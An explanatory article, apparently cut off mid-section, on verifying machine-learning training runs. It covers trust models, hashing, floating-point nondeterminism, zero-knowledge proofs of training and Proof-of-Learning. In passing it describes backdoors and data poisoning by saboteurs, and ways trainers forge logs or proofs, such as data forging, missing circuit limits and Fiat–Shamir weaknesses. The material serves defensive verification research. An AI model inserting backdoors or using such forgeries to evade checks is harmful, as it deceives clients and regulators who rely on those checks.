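# Trustless and trust-minimised AI training: what proofs, spot-checks and incentives guarantee

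## What it means to trust a training run

Training a large machine-learning model takes more computing power than most people or organisations own, so they rent it or pool it with others. Whoever wants the model then needs some way to tell whether the strangers who own the machines did the work they claim. Cryptographically trustless training provides a mathematical proof that holds however those strangers behave. The guarantee in trust-minimised training is weaker because it depends on a limited assumption about people, incentives or hardware, which the designers state openly.

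Suppose a client wants a language model with 8 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. She has the training data and the program but no hardware to run it on. She pays a company she found online to train the model, and weeks later it sends her a file of weights. The model works, but she does not know whether the company ran the full program, used her data, or added something of its own. Researchers call the company the trainer and whoever checks its claim the verifier. The client could repeat the training and compare the results, but she lacks the hardware, so any useful check must take far less computation than the training itself.

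How much this matters depends partly on how far such training can grow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the computing power used in internet training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. But the largest internet runs used only about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest models of the time. If both rates held, the gap would close in five and a half years, though Epoch AI thinks these networks are unlikely to gather enough machines to reach the frontier this decade. Their growth also matters to regulators, who can monitor a few giant data centres much more easily than thousands of small ones.

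Epoch AI lists trust and coordination among the extra difficulties of training over the internet. It expects that they will not ultimately prevent such training from scaling up, but gives no separate argument about trust. Two of the three largest runs in its count, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, admitted only approved participants, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues point out in *Covenant-72B* (2026), so their success shows what known partners can do together. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that anyone with suitable hardware could help train, is better evidence for Epoch AI's view. But a run can produce a good model even if no one can verify how each participant worked.

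### What a file of weights leaves out

Training starts from weights that are usually random and improves them in small steps. In each step, the program takes a batch of examples from the training data. The forward pass computes the model's predictions for the batch and a loss, a number that measures how wrong they are. The backward pass computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed. A rule called the optimiser then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also keeps two running averages for each weight and uses them in later updates. A long run takes many thousands of steps. The trainer occasionally saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimiser's running averages.

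The client receives only the final weights, which may reveal little about the training run. A toy model with a single weight, w, illustrates this. Its loss for a number x in the training data is ½(w − x)², so the gradient on a batch is w minus the batch's average. The weight starts at 0, and each step subtracts one tenth of the gradient. On the batch {1, 5}, whose average is 3, the gradient is −3 and w becomes 0.3. The batch {2, 4} has the same average, so it gives the same gradient and the same new weight. The two runs stay identical however many steps follow.

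*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines two datasets as forgeable if a trainer could feasibly obtain the same weights from either one, up to a small error at each step. A lemma in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that when the error is zero, training can reach exactly the same set of models from either dataset. No inspection of the weights could then establish which dataset the trainer used.

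Matching billions of weights exactly is much harder than in the toy example, so the practical worry is a near match. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes a model owner who replaces a batch containing a disputed example, perhaps a copyrighted one, with a batch that lacks it and yields a nearly identical model. The owner can then claim to have trained on the substitute batch.

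A model's weights carry traces of its training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) used a model's weights to select texts from a large corpus. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on those texts sometimes came close to the original model's performance. No one knows how much of the original data can be extracted this way. Substitute texts that work nearly as well as the original data are also poor evidence of which texts the trainer used.

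### Who has to behave well

The word "trustless" comes from blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. In his 2020 essay "Trust Models", reprinted in the book *Proof of Stake*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin defines trust as "the use of any assumptions about the behavior of other people". He compares degrees of trust by asking how many people must behave as expected, out of how many, what motives they need, and how badly the system fails if people don't behave that way.

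A claim about a training run is cryptographically trustless if, whatever the participants do, a verifier can wrongly accept it only when a stated cryptographic assumption or the software implementing the cryptography fails. A system is trust-minimised if its guarantee depends on a reduced and explicitly stated assumption about people, incentives or hardware.

| Who must behave well | What the client assumes | What would break it |
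|---|---|---|
| Nobody (0 of N) | The cryptography and its software are sound | A flaw in either |
| One of N | At least one trainer or watcher is honest | All of them collude or share a fault |
| A majority of N | More than half are honest | A large coalition, or one party posing as many |
| Profit-seekers | Cheating costs more than it earns | A cheater with other motives or outside income |
| A chip maker | The chip is intact and reports truthfully | A design flaw, physical tampering or a dishonest maker |

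Buterin's example of "0 of N" is a user who checks a block of transactions personally. The client cannot practically do the same for a training run, but she can check a short proof. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verde* that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

Much more efficient designs become possible if the client is willing to rely on at least one participant being honest. She might give the same job to several trainers and take the majority answer, which works if most of them are honest. Arun and colleagues show that with an efficient way to settle disagreements, she gets the right result if any one trainer is honest. Buterin regards needing one honest participant out of N as much closer to needing none than to needing a majority. The number of trainers can be misleading, though, because five who rent from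 the same data centre may all fail together. Buterin adds that even the correctness of one's own software usually depends on a few people somewhere spotting the bugs, so removing the need for one honest participant may add less safety than it seems to. Pooled training with no checks is at the far end of his scale, since every participant's update goes into the shared model and all N have to behave.

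Some designs can't be described by counting honest people. Arbitrum's *Trust-efficient design* defines a trust assumption as an assumption that some party, or some quorum of parties, is honest. A network that pays for good work and fines bad work instead assumes that participants will not cheat at a loss. A client may also rely on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a chip that protects a program from the machine's owner. She must then trust the chip's maker, and if there is only one maker, this is Buterin's "1 of 1".

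His question about failure matters as much as the head count. He separates liveness failures, in which users temporarily cannot do something, from safety failures, in which something happens that the system was meant to prevent. A stalled training job delays the client, but a wrong model that passes its check may be in use for months before anyone notices.

Some people use "trustless" more loosely than this, and others more strictly. Buterin concedes that no blockchain application is fully trustless, though some come closer than others. According to Blockworks, the "Trustless Manifesto" of November 2025 demands that a system have no critical secrets, no indispensable intermediaries and no unverifiable outcomes. By contrast, the "trustless peers" in the subtitle of *Covenant-72B* are participants who can join the run without vetting, and the phrase does not imply any proof of what they computed.

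### What a check can show

A verifier's acceptance of a training run may support quite different claims. One is that the stated program ran on the stated data. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call this computational integrity, and note that cryptography can certify it with only a negligible probability that a forgery succeeds. They distinguish it from data integrity, the assurance that a program really fetched its data from the named source. In their example, a check can confirm that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained. Similarly, a proof that the trainer used the dataset the client specified doesn't show whether somebody had planted harmful examples in it beforehand.

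Another claim is that a contribution improved the model. In the Covenant-72B run, the validator, which scored contributions, compared the model's loss on small samples of text before and after applying a participant's update. This test can reward useful work without checking how the participant produced it. Without that check, however, it can miss an update that lowers the loss on the sampled text but harms the model's performance elsewhere.

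The verifier may also test only the finished model for a stated property. Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, against 65.6 per cent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre. Anyone with the published weights can repeat that test without trusting any participant. But the score covers only the questions in the test. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, could leave every answer unchanged.

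One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A faithful run on poor data produces a poor model, and a model with excellent scores may come from a trainer who skipped steps or used different data than agreed.

### Lazy trainers and saboteurs

A check has to catch different things depending on what the cheater wants. A lazy trainer wants the fee without the expense of training. Arun and colleagues give the example of a server that trains for less time than it claims and returns an approximate result. A saboteur wants a different model, and might poison the data or insert a backdoor. Sabotage need not save computation, and may take more work than honest training.

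Spot-checks, in which the verifier checks only a sample of the steps, are much better at catching a lazy trainer than a saboteur. Suppose the trainer has recorded every step and faked a fraction f of them, and that replaying a faked step always exposes it. A verifier who replays k steps at random misses all the fakes with a probability of about (1 − f)^k. With 30 replays, a lazy trainer who faked a tenth of the run escapes about 4 per cent of the time, while a saboteur who altered one step in 100,000 escapes 99.97 per cent of the time. A lazy trainer has to fake many steps to save much money, which makes the fakes easy to find by sampling. Whether one altered step can do lasting damage depends on the attack, but a random sample will almost never include it.

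Many designs require the trainer to deposit a stake, which it loses if caught cheating. This can deter a rational adversary, who cheats only when it is profitable under the rewards and fines that the design counts. It does not deter a malicious adversary, who accepts the loss or has a backer who covers it.

### Hashes and commitments

Spot-checks need a record that the trainer cannot rewrite after learning which steps the verifier will examine. A hash function such as SHA-256, a common choice, can provide one by turning a file of any length into a 32-byte value called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Handing over the hash of a checkpoint therefore commits the trainer to that checkpoint. If the verifier later asks for the file, only the original will match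 the hash.

A hash is far smaller than the checkpoint it represents. A checkpoint of the client's model takes up about 96 gigabytes, with 8 billion weights at 4 bytes each and Adam's averages at twice that. Arun and colleagues measured a hashing time of around 15 seconds for a Llama model of that size on an ordinary processor. Hashing after each of 100,000 steps would therefore take more than 17 days if nothing ran in parallel, which is a reason to save and hash checkpoints only at intervals.

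A trainer can also commit to many pieces of data at once with a Merkle tree. The trainer hashes each piece, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. A change to any piece alters every hash above it, including the root, as Buterin explains in the Ethereum white paper. To show that a piece belongs to a tree of about a million pieces, the trainer sends that piece and 20 neighbouring hashes.

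A commitment stops a trainer from changing its claim later, but the trainer can still commit to an invented checkpoint. The verifier therefore still has to replay a step, hash the result and compare that hash with the committed one.

### Why honest machines disagree

They often do not agree, even when everyone is honest. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after nearly every operation. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total.

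On a machine that keeps three significant digits, the order of addition can change the result. If a = 1.00, b = 0.004 and c = 0.004, then (a + b) + c gives 1.00, because each addition produces 1.004, which the machine rounds to 1.00. But a + (b + c) gives 1.01, because b + c is 0.008 and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. This also happens on real machines, which keep more digits. In the 64-bit format that many programming languages use by default, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

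Training consists largely of long sums, and different hardware adds them up in different orders, which can change the final digits of the result. A graphics processor (GPU) may split a sum across thousands of lanes and then combine the partial results, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other, as *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes. The same high-level operation may also become different machine instructions on different chips. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), NVIDIA's documentation for cuDNN, its library of neural-network routines, does not guarantee identical bits across chip architectures for any routine. Even on one device, Arun and colleagues note, the arrangement of data in memory can change the order of addition. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so a difference in a final digit carries forward,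 and a single differing digit is enough to produce a completely different hash.

Designers can remove the disagreement by forcing every machine to add in the same order. Arun and colleagues wrote a library of operations for this, and OPEN-1B's makers released a tool that lets anyone audit any step of the model's pretraining, its main training phase, on common NVIDIA, Intel-type, ARM and Apple hardware. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) instead left the GPU's arithmetic unchanged. They ran tests to work out how NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication units round and in what order they add, then reproduced those multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor for three generations of GPU.

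The alternative is to accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets a tolerance for each type of operation, based partly on theoretical bounds on rounding error and partly on measured differences between machines, so trainers can keep their usual fast software. Honest trainers with unusual hardware fail the check if the tolerance is too tight, but a loose tolerance lets a cheater deviate by the permitted amount at every step, or forge a batch whose update is nearly right and have the difference accepted as rounding error.

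## Zero-knowledge proofs of training, from Kaizen to 2026

Cryptographic proofs of training avoid rounding differences between machines by replacing floating-point numbers with whole numbers, which every machine adds and multiplies in the same way. The trainer commits to the data and the starting weights, trains the model, and then proves that the agreed program produces the final weights from the starting ones.

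A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the data or the weights beyond the fact that the training was done correctly. The client with the 8-billion-weight model hardly needs this secrecy, because she supplied the data and will receive the weights. She needs a proof short enough to check. Allen and colleagues note that people in blockchain often call short proofs "ZK" whether or not they hide anything. Secrecy matters more when the trainer owns the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of banks that jointly train a model to detect money laundering. Each bank could prove to the government that it had trained correctly without showing anyone its customers' transactions.

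According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, but only for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Liang and colleagues reran the published code. For a model with about 1,000 weights, they report an hour for the commitment, ten minutes for the proof and a proof size of 350 megabytes. Deep networks have millions of weights or more, so designers of proofs for them had to find a much more efficient way to prove each training step.

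### From a training step to a list of equations

These proof systems compute in a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Results outside this range wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Liang and colleagues use a field with about 2^255 elements, but p = 101 is enough to show the method. To encode a weight, the trainer multiplies it by a fixed scale and drops any fraction. With a scale of 10, the weight 0.3 becomes 3, and −0.3 becomes −3, which wraps to 98.

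Multiplying two scaled integers also multiplies their scales. On a scale of 10, 0.3 × 0.5 becomes 3 × 5 = 15, which stands for 0.15 on a scale of 100, so the trainer has to divide by 10 to return to the original scale. A finite field has no division with remainder, so the trainer supplies a quotient of 1 and a remainder of 5, then proves that 15 = 10 × 1 + 5 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 9. The quotient stands for 0.1. Real training needs a much finer scale, and *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used 65,536.

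A training step then becomes a long list of equations between such numbers. In a fully connected network, where every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, the forward pass multiplies each layer's inputs by its weights. The backward pass uses two more matrix products per layer, one to carry the gradient to the layer below and one to get the gradient for the layer's own weights. The weight updates add more equations. The trainer commits to all these values and has to convince the verifier that every equation holds.

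### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, lets a verifier check a sum with a huge number of terms using very little arithmetic. Suppose the matrix X has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the matrix W has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the trainer claims that the product Y = XW has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

For large matrices, checking every entry of Y would mean repeating the multiplication, so the verifier extends each matrix past its edges and checks one entry there. Entries in the extension keep changing by the same amount at each step. With rows and columns numbered from 0, each step down in X adds (2, 2), so row 2 would be (5, 6). Each step to the right in W adds 1 to both entries, so column 3 would be (8, 10). Extending Y to row 2 and column 3 gives 100. If the trainer multiplied correctly, this has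 to equal 5 × 8 + 6 × 10, and it does. The verifier picks the row and column at random after the trainer has committed to the matrices, so the trainer cannot prepare for them.

With sumcheck, the verifier doesn't have to compute even this smaller sum. The trainer sends the polynomial g(b) = (5 + b)(8 + 2b) = 40 + 18b + 2b², which equals the first term of the sum, 40, at b = 0 and the second, 60, at b = 1. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 100, then picks a random b, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144, which wraps around to 43. The verifier now needs only one entry from each continued matrix: X at row 2, column 4, which is 9, and W at row 4, column 3, which is 16. Their product is also 144, so it matches g(4). The trainer supplies both entries using a polynomial commitment, with a short proof that each value fits the committed matrix.

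If the trainer had claimed 51 instead of 50, continuing the false Y to row 2 and column 3 would give 106, which wraps around to 5. The trainer would then need a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random b exposes the switch at least 99 times in 101. The false Y could also match the true one at the verifier's chosen row and column, which adds about 2 per cent to the trainer's chance of escaping detection. With 2^255 elements instead of 101, both chances are negligible.

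Each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The inputs of one layer are also the outputs of the layer below, so the value of X that the verifier still needs at the end of one check can become the claim to test in the next. The verifier works back through the network in this way, layer by layer. Cryptographers call this the GKR protocol, after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

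### Functions that sums and products cannot express

A network applies nonlinear functions between its matrix products, such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. No short formula of additions and multiplications does this in a finite field. Liang and colleagues use a public table that lists every permitted input with its output, and the trainer proves that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

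To do so, it first combines each pair into a single number using a random multiplier. Write s for the numbers the trainer used, t for the numbers in the table, and m for how often the trainer used each table entry. For a random β, the trainer then proves that

Σ 1/(β + s) = Σ m/(β + t).

A pair that is missing from the table adds a term to the left side that nothing on the right can cancel, except by a very unlikely coincidence. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can verify them. The verifier has to build the table, because a trainer who built it could substitute a different function.

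Some functions, such as the exponentials in softmax, would need an impossibly large table. A language model uses softmax to decide how much each earlier word counts. Liang and colleagues split the exponential's input into digits, look up each digit separately and multiply the results. Softmax still takes 56 to 64 per cent of their proving time on models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, while the large matrix products outside the attention mechanism take only a few seconds.

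### Kaizen and recursive proofs

Proving each iteration separately could leave the verifier with 100,000 proofs to check. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that combines these proofs into one by recursion. Checking a proof is a computation, so the trainer can write it as equations and prove that too. The proof for the second iteration certifies that the trainer computed that iteration correctly and holds a valid proof for the first. The third proof covers the second in the same way, and so on. The verifier checks only the latest proof, and the trainer need not decide in advance when to stop.

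Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 10 million weights and batches of 16 images. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that this was a simplified version smaller than the original VGG-11, and that the published results cover a single training step. The proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of iterations or the size of the dataset.

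The trainer needs about 15 minutes per iteration to produce that proof, even though Kaizen is 24 times faster than general-purpose recursion and has 27 times less memory overhead. At that rate, proving 100,000 iterations one after another would take about 2.9 years. A later version of the paper tests recursion arranged as a tree, in which each proof combines several others. In principle, this lets many machines prove different iterations at the same time, which would shorten the wait but leave the total work about the same.

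The client's model has 800 times as many weights. If proving time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, each iteration would take more than eight days to prove on the same machine. Kaizen therefore offers the guarantee she wants but is impractical for a model of that size. Designs such as Verde avoid most of the proving work by assuming that at least one trainer is honest. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) extends the recursive approach to recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every position in a sequence.

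### Why zkDL is so much faster

Sun and colleagues report that zkDL proves an update in under a second, including for a network with 10 million weights. zkDL appears about a thousand times faster than Kaizen, although the comparison is not direct because the two systems offer the verifier different things.

| | Kaizen | zkDL |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Simplified VGG-11 | Fully connected, eight hidden layers |
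| Batch size | 16 | 64 |
| Proving time per update | About 15 minutes | 0.86 seconds, averaged over 1,024 updates |
| Checking time | 0.13 seconds for the whole run | 0.19 seconds per update |
| Data for the verifier | 1.63 megabytes for the whole run | About 9 kilobytes per update |

zkDL gets its speed by proving many updates together. In most proof systems, ReLU gets in the way of this because each layer's result depends on the one before. Sun and colleagues have the trainer commit to the size and the sign of every number that enters a ReLU. The number −3, for example, has size 3 and sign 0. The verifier can recover the original number as 3 × (2 × 0 − 1) = −3 and the ReLU output as 3 × 0 = 0, and the same sign determines whether the gradient passes through on the way back. These are ordinary products, so no table of ReLU values is necessary.

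Once the trainer has committed to those sizes and signs, it no longer has to prove the layers one after another. It can stack similar matrix products from many layers and updates and prove them all at once, which suits a GPU well. With batches of 64, proving everything in order took 49 seconds per update. Combining the layers within an update cut this to 6.2 seconds, and combining 16 updates cut it to 0.84 seconds. Beyond 16 updates, the proving time stopped falling because the GPU ran out of memory, but the proofs kept getting smaller.

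Stacking requires the trainer to keep the weights from every update in the stack. For 1,024 updates of the client's model, that is about 33 terabytes at 4 bytes per weight. Because zkDL does not use recursion, the verifier's work also grows with the length of the run. At the rates in the table, 100,000 updates would take the trainer about 24 hours to prove and the verifier more than five hours to check, with about 870 megabytes of commitments to download.

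For a network this small, a client who is allowed to see the data would do better to repeat the training. One update takes roughly 4 billion arithmetic operations, which the A100 GPU in Sun and colleagues' tests can do in a few milliseconds, while checking the proof takes 190 milliseconds. zkDL makes more sense in the setting its designers describe, where an AI company has to convince a government agency without handing over its data or weights. Kaizen's recursion is slow, but it produces a proof that takes little computation to check, which a client with no hardware needs.

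### Proving a score instead of a training run

Proving training is harder for language models, though fine-tuning is more manageable if it changes only a few weights. One such method, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that a system called VeriLoRA proves one LoRA step in about 250 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take about three days to prove. Pretraining takes many more steps and changes every weight.

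Liang and colleagues reduce the computation by leaving training out of the proof. In zkLLMPoT, the trainer and an auditor agree on the model's architecture and on a measure, such as the loss on a piece of text. The auditor chooses the text only after the trainer has committed to a finished checkpoint, so the trainer cannot tune the model to it. The trainer then proves that the committed weights give the claimed score on that text. The proof covers only one forward pass, so the computation it requires does not depend on how long training lasted.

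Liang and colleagues give proving times on an A100 of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes under half a second in every case. These times cover only the operations they benchmarked. They timed each operation separately on made-up numbers of the right dimensions and added up the results, estimating some of the times for nonlinear functions from measurements at other sizes. Nobody has yet timed a complete proof for a real model. The trainer must also commit to the weights once, which takes 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and, at the rates they report, about half an hour for 13 billion weights.

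zkLLMPoT proves only a property of the checkpoint, whereas Kaizen proves that the trainer carried out the training. A trainer who copied a competitor's weights or trained on forbidden data could therefore produce an equally valid zkLLMPoT proof. Liang and colleagues call zkLLMPoT more efficient than earlier systems because it certifies a much larger model in less time than Kaizen needs for one iteration, but this comparison is misleading because the systems prove different things. The timings also assume a single passage of 512 tokens (a few hundred words), which is little evidence about a language model, and every further passage adds to the proving time.

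The client, who will have the weights and can run any test she likes, would gain little from such a proof. It is useful to someone who will never see the weights, such as a regulator checking a company's claim about its private model or a customer who can reach the model only over the internet.

### Proofs for the arithmetic that GPUs actually use

All the proofs described so far are for whole-number arithmetic, but GPUs train models in floating point. Two lines of work in 2026 try to close this gap.

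One approach is to make the proof system tolerate rounding. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies proofs in which the trainer and the verifier both calculate only approximately. The verifier uses two error thresholds. If the exact answer is 2 and the thresholds are 0.001 and 0.1, the verifier always accepts an honest trainer's claim of 2.0005 and almost always rejects a claim of 2.5, whatever the trainer does. It may accept or reject 2.05.

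Sumcheck relies on false polynomials giving detectably wrong values. In a finite field, any wrong value fails the check. With approximate numbers, however, a cheating trainer can shrink its error a little in each round until it falls within the tolerance. Bitan and colleagues found a way to limit this for sumcheck on its own, and Das and colleagues extend the result to whole circuits of additions and multiplications. They take all the verifier's random points from a circle in the complex plane, where they can bound how far an error can shrink. They also choose the tolerances in reverse order, starting from the last check, so that a large error in the output remains too large to pass at every step.

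So far these are theorems, with no timings for a neural network. The circuits only add and multiply, so functions such as ReLU would need separate treatment. The number of digits the honest trainer needs grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the circuit, and a training run is extremely deep because each step depends on the one before. Designers would probably have to cut the run into shorter pieces, each with a tolerance a cheater could exploit.

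The other approach proves the GPU's own rounding exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose such a design for pretraining frontier models. Before the run, the trainer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the program. During the run, it commits to several intermediate results per layer at every step. The auditor later picks steps at random, and the trainer repeats them to prove that the results match the commitments. The proof runs on a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a general-purpose program for proving that other programs ran correctly, with added routines that reproduce the number formats GPUs use.

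Because a trainer could commit to an invented run, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the auditor to install devices that record the traffic between the trainer's machines. The design depends on those devices and on whoever installs and guards them, so it is trust-minimised rather than trustless. The proofs cover only a random sample of steps, and only some of the numbers within each step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues appeal to the PCP theorem, which lets a verifier check a whole proof by reading a few random places in it. But the theorem requires the prover to write the proof in a redundant form that spreads any error widely. Raw training results have no such redundancy, so unless the design adds it, a saboteur who alters one step would probably escape detection, as with any other spot-check.

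They forecast that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or mid-2029. They expect training to cost 2 to 10 per cent more, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run, not counting the cost of the proofs. The largest part of this comes from forcing GPUs to give identical results every time, which added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent in tests on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs. They have not yet built the whole system or measured its performance, and they list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each word), both of which are now common in frontier AI.

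### What a valid proof still assumes

Soundness means that a trainer has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. In zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues put the chance of a false claim passing the verifier's random tests by luck at below 2^−209. The larger risk is that somebody breaks the commitments, whose security depends on the discrete logarithm problem. In certain mathematical groups, multiplying an element by a large number is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover that number from the result on an ordinary computer. A trainer who could do so could commit to one set of weights and later reveal another. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problem, so these proofs would no longer convince anyone who thought the trainer had one.

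Some proof systems also need a trusted setup before anyone can use them. Somebody generates public values from secret random numbers and must then destroy the secrets, because anyone who keeps them can forge proofs. Many people usually take part, and the setup is safe if at least one of them deletes their share, which is Buterin's "one of N" trust model again. zkDL and zkLLMPoT both use Hyrax, a commitment scheme that needs no such secret.

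In the sumcheck example, a live verifier picked the random numbers after the trainer had committed to its answers. If other people are to check a proof later, the trainer has to produce it alone, so designers usually use the Fiat–Shamir method, which takes each "random" number from a hash of everything the trainer has written so far. This adds the assumption that the trainer can't exploit the hash function any more than it could exploit a live verifier's choices.

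In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that this can fail for a widely studied proof system based on GKR. For any hash function the designers choose, an attacker can construct a program and prove a false output for it. The program can even always give the same results as an honest one, differing only in its internal structure. The attacker needs control over how the program is turned into equations, so the result doesn't show that a trainer can forge a proof for equations the client wrote independently. But the client should check any equations the trainer prepares. In zkLLMPoT's protocol the trainer prepares them, so a careful auditor would repeat that step. zkDL's protocol avoids this problem by using a live verifier.

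Mistakes in the equations, which cryptographers call the circuit, are a more ordinary danger. In the earlier example, the trainer had to prove that 15 = 10 × 1 + 5 and that the remainder lay between 0 and 9. If a programmer forgets the limit on the remainder, the trainer can claim a quotient of 7 and a remainder of 46. 10 × 7 + 46 is 116, which wraps around to 15, so the equation holds and the verifier accepts the false claim that 0.3 × 0.5 is 0.7, even though the cryptography works correctly.

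Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, report that attackers have used missing limits of this kind to forge transactions in working systems. Programmers are strongly tempted to remove limits because every equation adds to the proving time. Xue and colleagues' tool safely removed a quarter of the equations on average from circuits for running neural networks, and cut proving time by a third. Removing them by hand is risky. If x + y = 10, for example, a rule that either number lies between 0 and 10 makes the same rule for the other unnecessary. Either rule can therefore be deleted, but a programmer who deletes both leaves x free to take any value. Circuits for training must also include the backward pass and the updates, which gives programmers more places to make such a mistake.

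Finally, the whole-number program has to match the training that took place. The proof describes the run that produced the client's weights only if the trainer used whole numbers in that run. If it trained in floating point as usual and then proved a whole-number version, the proof describes a similar run with somewhat different weights, and the client has to decide how much difference to accept. Whole-number training may also work less well. On zkDL's scale, the smallest change to a weight is about 0.000015, so smaller updates would be lost unless the program kept extra digits. Sun and colleagues report that no number in their experiments grew too large for the format, but they tested only small networks. Even an exact match does not rule out poisoned data or a trainer that chose the run's random numbers to its own advantage.

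## Proof-of-Learning and how its spot-checks were broken

Repeating a training step takes far less computation than proving it cryptographically. A verifier who accepts a weaker guarantee can therefore replay part of the trainer's log and trust the rest. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first such scheme for neural networks. Within months, other researchers had forged logs that passed its checks.

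Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind. The first is checking training that a client runs on machines she does not control. The second is resolving an ownership dispute in which a thief has copied the finished weights and claims to have trained them. The real owner produces the training log as evidence, but this settles the dispute only if the thief cannot forge a convincing log with less work than training takes.

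### Replaying part of the log

The trainer saves the weights every k steps and records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It encrypts the log for the verifier and publishes a time-stamped signature of it, so that nobody can copy the log and claim to have had it first.

The verifier starts with a statistical test of whether the initial weights look like fresh random numbers. Then it chooses segments of the log to replay. From the saved weights W_t, it repeats the k recorded steps, arrives at its own weights W′_{t+k}, and accepts the segment if

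d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ,

where d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. The tolerance has to be larger than the differences between honest machines, but smaller than the distance between two models that separate parties trained independently.

Jia and colleagues measured these distances on two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training pictures, in 10 and 100 categories respectively. A run had 200 epochs (passes through the data) of 390 steps each, or 78,000 steps. When they replayed ResNet-20 one step at a time, the error was about 0.1 per cent of the distance between independent models. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches, the error was about 95 per cent of that distance. The verifier therefore has to check the log in short segments.

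Short segments need a lot of storage. Saving a 96-gigabyte checkpoint of the client's model after each of 100,000 steps would take 9.6 petabytes. Long segments need less storage but more computation from the verifier, who has to replay all k steps of any segment it picks. Jia and colleagues found that saving a checkpoint about once an epoch kept the error well below the distance between unrelated models. But replaying one such segment per epoch would repeat the entire run, compared with about a quarter of it when k = 100.

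### Why the verifier checked the largest updates

In each epoch, the verifier replays the Q segments in which the weights moved furthest. Honest updates tend to be small because large ones overshoot. Jia and colleagues expected a forger's errors to show up most clearly in large updates.

Jia and colleagues considered a forgery in which a thief joins a short genuine training run from random weights to a little genuine further training of the stolen model. Every step in the combined log is real except the jump between the two. A verifier that replayed 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have only a 1 in 390 chance of checking the jump. In their tests, the jump was much larger than any honest update, so checking the largest update in each epoch was enough to find it.

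A thief might also work backwards from the stolen weights. Reversing one step means finding earlier weights W_{t−1} that satisfy

W_{t−1} − η∇L(W_{t−1}) = W_t,

where η is the learning rate and ∇L the gradient. Testing even one candidate requires computing a gradient, which is most of the work of a training step, so reversing the whole run should cost at least as much as training. Taking fewer, larger backward steps did not help, since in tests on a small network the replay error quickly grew too large.

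From this, Jia and colleagues claimed that forging a proof takes at least as much work as training. Their formal conjecture was narrower and covered only reversing training by numerical root-finding. A forger doesn't have to reverse training if a log full of false steps can pass the check.

### Forgeries that fit inside the tolerance

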